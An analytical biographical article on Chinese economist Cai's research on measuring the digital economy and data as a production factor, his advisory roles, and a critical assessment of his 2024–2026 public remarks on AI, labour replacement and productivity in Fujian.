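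One way to estimate this second part is to use the same quantities as Cai and Zhang's work on ICT. Suppose a textile mill has value added of 100 million yuan. By the cost-of-use formula, its computers and software account for 5 million of that, and better scheduling adds another 3 million through higher TFP. A strict measure would attribute 8 million yuan to digital technology, while a looser one might include all the cloth the mill sells online. The think tank separated the two channels and found that in most industries, digital inputs did more to displace other inputs than to raise TFP.

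Errors accumulate under this method because growth accounting measures changes from year to year, and a researcher who wants a total has to add up contributions from some starting date. Attributing half a percentage point too much growth to digital technology every year for 20 years would inflate its share by nearly a tenth of GDP, almost as much as all the core industries produce.

CAICT's figures also have the odd implication that the rest of the economy barely grew in 2024. CAICT reports that the digital economy grew by 9.69% that year before adjusting for inflation, 5.5 points faster than GDP. At about 43% of GDP, the digital economy would account for about 4 of the 4.2 points of GDP growth. Part of its growth probably comes from reclassifying existing output. When a factory installs new software, some of its output can be counted as digital even if it produces no more than before.

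An article in the Chinese magazine *数字经济* (2025) therefore advises caution with any figure for the digital economy's share of GDP, and recommends that government departments rely on official statistics, because the digital part of a traditional industry is hard to separate from the rest. Other researchers are trying to separate it more carefully. *Accounting for the Scale of the Digital Economy* combines national accounts with growth accounting, partly because estimates of ICT's contribution to China's growth vary so much. In *数字经济全口径增加值核算方法研究*, Ren Xue, Qin Yao and colleagues (2026) propose special surveys to measure how much of each industry's output is digital, a method they tested in Chongqing. Surveys would replace some of the modeller's assumptions with answers from firms, though firms may not know what their software is worth either.

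### Data as a factor of production

Cai's other 2021 article, written with Ma Wenjun (马文君) for the same IQTE journal, is about how data affects high-quality development and what constrains data flows. The Chinese leadership had recently added data to its list of factors of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology.

Data differ from the older factors of production because many users can use the same data at once. Two couriers cannot drive the same van at the same time, but both of them and a city planner can use the same traffic data. The benefit to the economy therefore depends on how widely data circulate as well as on how much firms collect, which is the basic economic case for removing obstacles to data flows.

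It is also why firms may share too little data. In 2020 the American economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti showed that a company may hoard its data because it fears a rival will use them to displace it. In their model, giving consumers ownership of the data came close to the best outcome, because consumers could sell the same data to many firms while taking their own privacy into account. In practice, most people don't know what their data are worth and have no easy way to bargain over them.

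Xu and colleagues found several competing proposals in the Chinese literature. One would give ownership to whoever produces a dataset and compensate the people or firms that supplied the raw information. Another would regulate how data are controlled, licensed and transferred, under principles of fairness and non-discrimination. Legal scholars concerned with national security wanted reviews and export controls that would deliberately restrict flows of important data. China passed laws on data security and personal information later in 2021, and in December 2022 it set aside the question of ownership by creating separate rights to hold data, to process them and to sell products made from them.

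Data are also hard to handle in growth accounting. A retailer that records its customers' purchases pays nothing for the information, so the accounts show no investment. If the records help it stock the right goods, its output rises and the gain is counted as TFP. Some of what economists call technical progress may therefore be a return on uncounted data.

### Reception

By April 2022 Cai was among the more prolific Chinese authors on the digital economy. Xu and colleagues' table lists him eighth with 11 articles, tied with Xie Kang and Yao Zhanqi. Qi Yudong came first with 25. The sample contains 3,643 core-journal papers on the subject "digital economy" from CNKI, China's main database of academic journals. The ranking counts papers, including co-written ones, rather than citations.

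Cai's approach was less common than his rank might suggest. "Total factor productivity" appeared as a keyword only 25 times in the sample, compared with 161 for "digital transformation" and 76 for "artificial intelligence". The journals that published most on the subject specialised in commerce and taxation. Few of the other authors asked how much digital technology had added to productivity, the question Cai had brought from his work on ICT.

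## Institute leadership and public statements on AI, 2022–2026

In August 2022, when the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences posted his CV, Cai was a senior research fellow at IQTE and the director of one of its divisions, most likely the digital economy research office. He was head of that office when he spoke at a roundtable in June 2024. By October 2026 he was deputy director of the institute, his title in Guangming Online's *【理响中国·幸福有“理”】AI拼才会赢，闯出数智新未来* (2026), a programme about AI in Fujian province. He was probably promoted between the roundtable and the programme. By then he had worked at IQTE for 20 years.

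### Advisory work

Outside the institute, Cai has advised three government bodies and belonged to several learned societies. The table combines his CV with an undated author note published with his chapter on new information technology, so some of these roles may have ended.

| Organisation | Cai's role |
|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency | Member of the expert advisory committee on "Internet Plus" |
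| Ministry of Science and Technology | Expert in the assessment group for a major project on chip manufacturing |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Expert adviser on the information industry's plan for 2021–2025 |
| National society for quantitative economics | Executive member of the council |
| National society for information economics | Member of the academic committee |
| National society for technical economics | Member of the council |
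| National society for promoting high-tech industry | Member of the council |
| Operations Research Society | Member |
| Research centre on AI, the economy and society | Member of the academic committee |

Internet Plus was a 2015 policy to spread the internet through traditional industries, and the chip project funded Chinese chipmaking equipment and processes. Cai has therefore advised on both producing and using digital technology. He also supervises doctoral students, and the university lists him in a doctoral programme on innovation and leadership. Neither record mentions an editorial post.

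Much of Cai's policy advice is not public. According to the author note, he has written more than 60 internal briefs for officials and almost 70 journal articles. National leaders wrote comments on more than ten of the briefs. Such a comment (批示) can be an instruction to a ministry or little more than a sign that the leader has read the document. He also won a CASS special prize for policy advice, according to the note. The subjects of the briefs are not listed, so outsiders can't tell how many concern AI or whether any of them changed policy. His few public remarks on AI since the release of ChatGPT probably don't cover everything he has told the government.

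### Generative AI and the replacement of labour

The roundtable on 29 June 2024 was about how universities should train people for the digital economy. The journal of the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences printed the main points of all six speakers. Cai wanted graduates who combine economics and management with computing and with statistics or data science. He said degrees up to master's level should prepare people to manage data and digital projects in companies and government.

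Cai said doctoral students should work on frontier questions, including how to rebuild the microeconomic foundations of economics. He did not explain what he would rebuild. One candidate is the textbook assumption that one person's use of a good leaves less of it for others, which does not hold for data.

He then said that such training was difficult, partly because a course covering several disciplines can leave students with only a superficial knowledge of each. He saw a more serious difficulty in the coming revolution in artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, which he expected to replace labour on a large scale. Generative AI could already supply many skills, and many traditional jobs faced some risk. Universities therefore had to judge accurately which skills machines could replace, and find jobs whose skills were harder to replace.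 He added that future breakthroughs might reorganise the economy in unexpected ways.

Cai was the only one of the six to raise the issue of AI replacing labour. His emphasis had shifted since 2019, when he and Chen Nan published an article whose title linked AI with high-quality employment.

The warning is somewhat at odds with a 2023 report Cai cited, in which the recruitment company Renrui and Deloitte China put China's shortage of digital staff at 25 to 30 million people and growing. That figure describes what employers lacked at the time. If AI takes over much of the digital work such as routine programming and data cleaning, part of the shortage could disappear before new students graduate. A recruitment company also has an interest in telling employers that staff are scarce.

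Cai recommended part-time master's degrees for people already in work, and permanent arrangements for universities to consult and regularly survey employers. Employers notice early when they no longer need a skill, so universities could learn of the change from surveys before it appears in official statistics. But employers know their present needs better than their future ones, and Cai also noted that breakthroughs can be unexpected, so any list of safe skills may soon be out of date. Part-time degrees also do little for young people who can't find a first job.

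Another speaker, Yin Feng of Shanghai University, brought up digital ethics and security. Cai's comments on jobs are his only known public remarks on the risks of AI, and he is not known to have made a statement on AI safety or regulation.

### The Fujian programme

Guangming Online, the website of a Communist Party newspaper, made the 2026 programme with the internet office of the party's Fujian committee. It is part of a series in which scholars visit Fujian to trace how "Digital Fujian", a plan Xi Jinping proposed in 2000 when he was the province's governor, led to "Digital China". The title plays on a well-known song about striving to win, replacing the Chinese word for love, *ai*, with "AI". Cai was the guest scholar. The programme was meant to celebrate the province's record, so it was not a suitable place to raise doubts about AI.

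His first conversation was with Xu Jun, a vice-president for design at Meitu, a photo-editing company in Xiamen. In the second half of 2025 Meitu launched RoboNeo, an AI agent that edits pictures. A user describes the result they want in ordinary language, and RoboNeo divides the request into steps and carries them out. Meitu trains its own models and tests other companies' models so that it can use the best one for each task, such as making posters or marketing videos. Cai described the product as an integrator that picks the best combination of models for each request.

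According to Xu, RoboNeo passed a million monthly users in its first month and topped the app charts in 26 countries. He added that Meitu's tools let one person do work that used to need a team, such as filming and editing a teaching video.

Cai concluded that such applications had greatly raised productivity in several service industries, and that efficiency could rise a thousandfold. He called this typical of new quality productive forces (新质生产力), the Chinese leadership's term for growth driven by innovation and high productivity. He gave no measurements and did not say whether he meant output per hour of work or TFP.

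Nothing Xu told him comes close to a factor of a thousand. User numbers measure an app's popularity, not whether it saves anyone time. If one person with AI does the work of a team of five, output per worker rises fivefold.

Software can make a single step of a job a thousand times faster. Suppose a professional takes 50 minutes to retouch a photograph and the software takes three seconds. If the customer still spends five minutes explaining what she wants and checking the result, the whole job is only about ten times faster.

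Cai used a much stricter standard in his research. For their 2015 study of ICT, he and Zhang Junnan had to estimate the quantity and annual cost of firms' equipment before they could attribute any growth to TFP. An economist applying the same procedure to Meitu would have to count its computing power, the designers who refine its models and any fees it pays for other companies' models. The economist would also need a price index for edited pictures. If the price of an edit fell by 99% and customers ordered 50 times as many, revenue would halve, and an economist who looked only at revenue would conclude that the industry had shrunk.

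Even a real thousandfold gain would do little for the whole economy if it were limited to a few services. If photo editing and similar work make up 0.1% of all costs, making them a thousand times cheaper saves just under 0.1% of the total, and making them ten times cheaper saves 0.09%.

Xu said ordinary users can now do the work of designers, photographers and retouchers themselves. Some of this work meets new demand, since a small online shop may never have been able to afford a designer. But if retouchers really became a thousand times as productive, customers would have to order a thousand times as many pictures to keep them all in work. Cai did not repeat his 2024 warning about the replacement of labour.

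### From AI to productivity

The more substantial part of the programme was Cai's conversation with Ji Rongrong, who heads Fujian's group of AI experts and is assistant to the president of Xiamen University. Ji said that Fujian has five industrial chains each worth a trillion yuan, including textiles and footwear, chemicals and new energy. Since 2024 the province has supported two batches of AI models for particular industries, including a model that Xiamen University is developing with the sportswear company Anta. At an AI innovation centre in Xiamen, companies bring problems to university staff, who solve them and train students in the process. The city provides computing power and premises.

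Cai replied that AI becomes new quality productive forces and raises TFP only when people put it to solid use throughout the real economy. In Chinese policy, the real economy usually means the production of goods and services, as opposed to finance and property speculation. He praised Fujian for its low-key, practical approach. His argument is close to that of his earlier chapter on new information technology. It also follows official doctrine, since Xi said in 2024 that a large rise in TFP is the core mark of new quality productive forces.

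For example, if a clothing factory uses an AI model to plan its cutting better and wastes 12% of its cloth instead of 15%, it gets about 3.5% more clothing from the same cloth. TFP rises if the model costs less than it saves. Thousands of factories could achieve this gain, though it is far smaller than a thousandfold.

Taken literally, Cai's claim is almost true by definition, because an AI model that nobody uses adds to neither output nor efficiency. In practice, it is an argument for prioritising spending on AI adoption over a race to build the largest models, much as Huang Qunhui and He Jun had recommended for ICT. The argument is good when capable models are cheap and widely available. But Meitu relies partly on models that other companies built, and if those companies stopped improving them or closed off access, Fujian's firms would have less to adopt.

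The programme contains little evidence that adoption has raised productivity in Fujian so far. Ji said that the province's companies are among the more digitised in China, but gave no figure, and neither he nor Cai reported a result for the Anta model. A clear strength of the Xiamen centre is that its projects start from problems companies actually have. But free computing power can make a project profitable for a company even when its full cost exceeds its benefit. To find out whether adoption raises productivity, an economist would have to add the city's spending to the inputs and compare factories that adopted the models early with similar ones that waited.

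### China's four advantages

Cai ended the programme by naming four advantages he thought China had in AI: the socialist system, the size of the market, a complete industrial base and plentiful talent. The list comes from the fourth plenum of the party's 20th Central Committee, and Cai applied it to AI.

For the political system, he pointed to infrastructure. Early plans for Digital Fujian began with networks and online government, and Cai regards such investment as the best way for an active state to guide industry, because it makes it cheaper for companies to try new technology. This is a standard argument in economics, since a small firm could not pay for a data network alone but thousands of firms can share one. The argument is weaker for computing centres, which private companies also build and which lose value quickly if local governments build more than anyone needs.

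Most of his figures concerned the market. China has more than 1.4 billion people and 1.1 billion internet users, and over a billion people use the mobile internet every day. GDP per head rose from $10,632 in 2020 to $13,445 in 2024, an increase of about 6% a year in dollar terms. Cai argued that higher incomes change what people buy and create new uses for AI.

GDP per head overstates this demand, however, because Chinese households save heavily and consume an unusually small share of what the country produces. Cai knew the problem well, having written about the savings rate with Wang Tongsan and about rural consumption in a 2009 article for *China Economist*. The programme's main example, RoboNeo, is also evidence against strong demand at home, since it succeeded abroad. Ji called the home market a "red ocean", meaning it was crowded and fiercely competitive, and wanted Chinese AI to expand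 into Southeast Asia and the BRICS countries. Xiamen University already has a campus in Malaysia with 10,000 students, where it is introducing AI courses that use Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

On industry, Cai argued that a Chinese company can specialise in one stage of production because it will easily find suppliers and customers for the others, and that improvements at one stage lead to improvements at the rest. This describes clothing or consumer electronics well, but China's industrial base is less complete in AI because the United States restricts its access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Cai had helped to assess the state's chip-making project, but he did not mention chips in the programme.

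His last point was that China has become the main country for training top AI specialists, and that ethnic Chinese researchers dominate leading teams in Silicon Valley as well as start-ups in China. He gave no numbers. A strong presence in Silicon Valley is evidence of good schools and universities more than of an advantage for China's economy, since an engineer who trains in Beijing and works in California adds mainly to American output unless she later returns.
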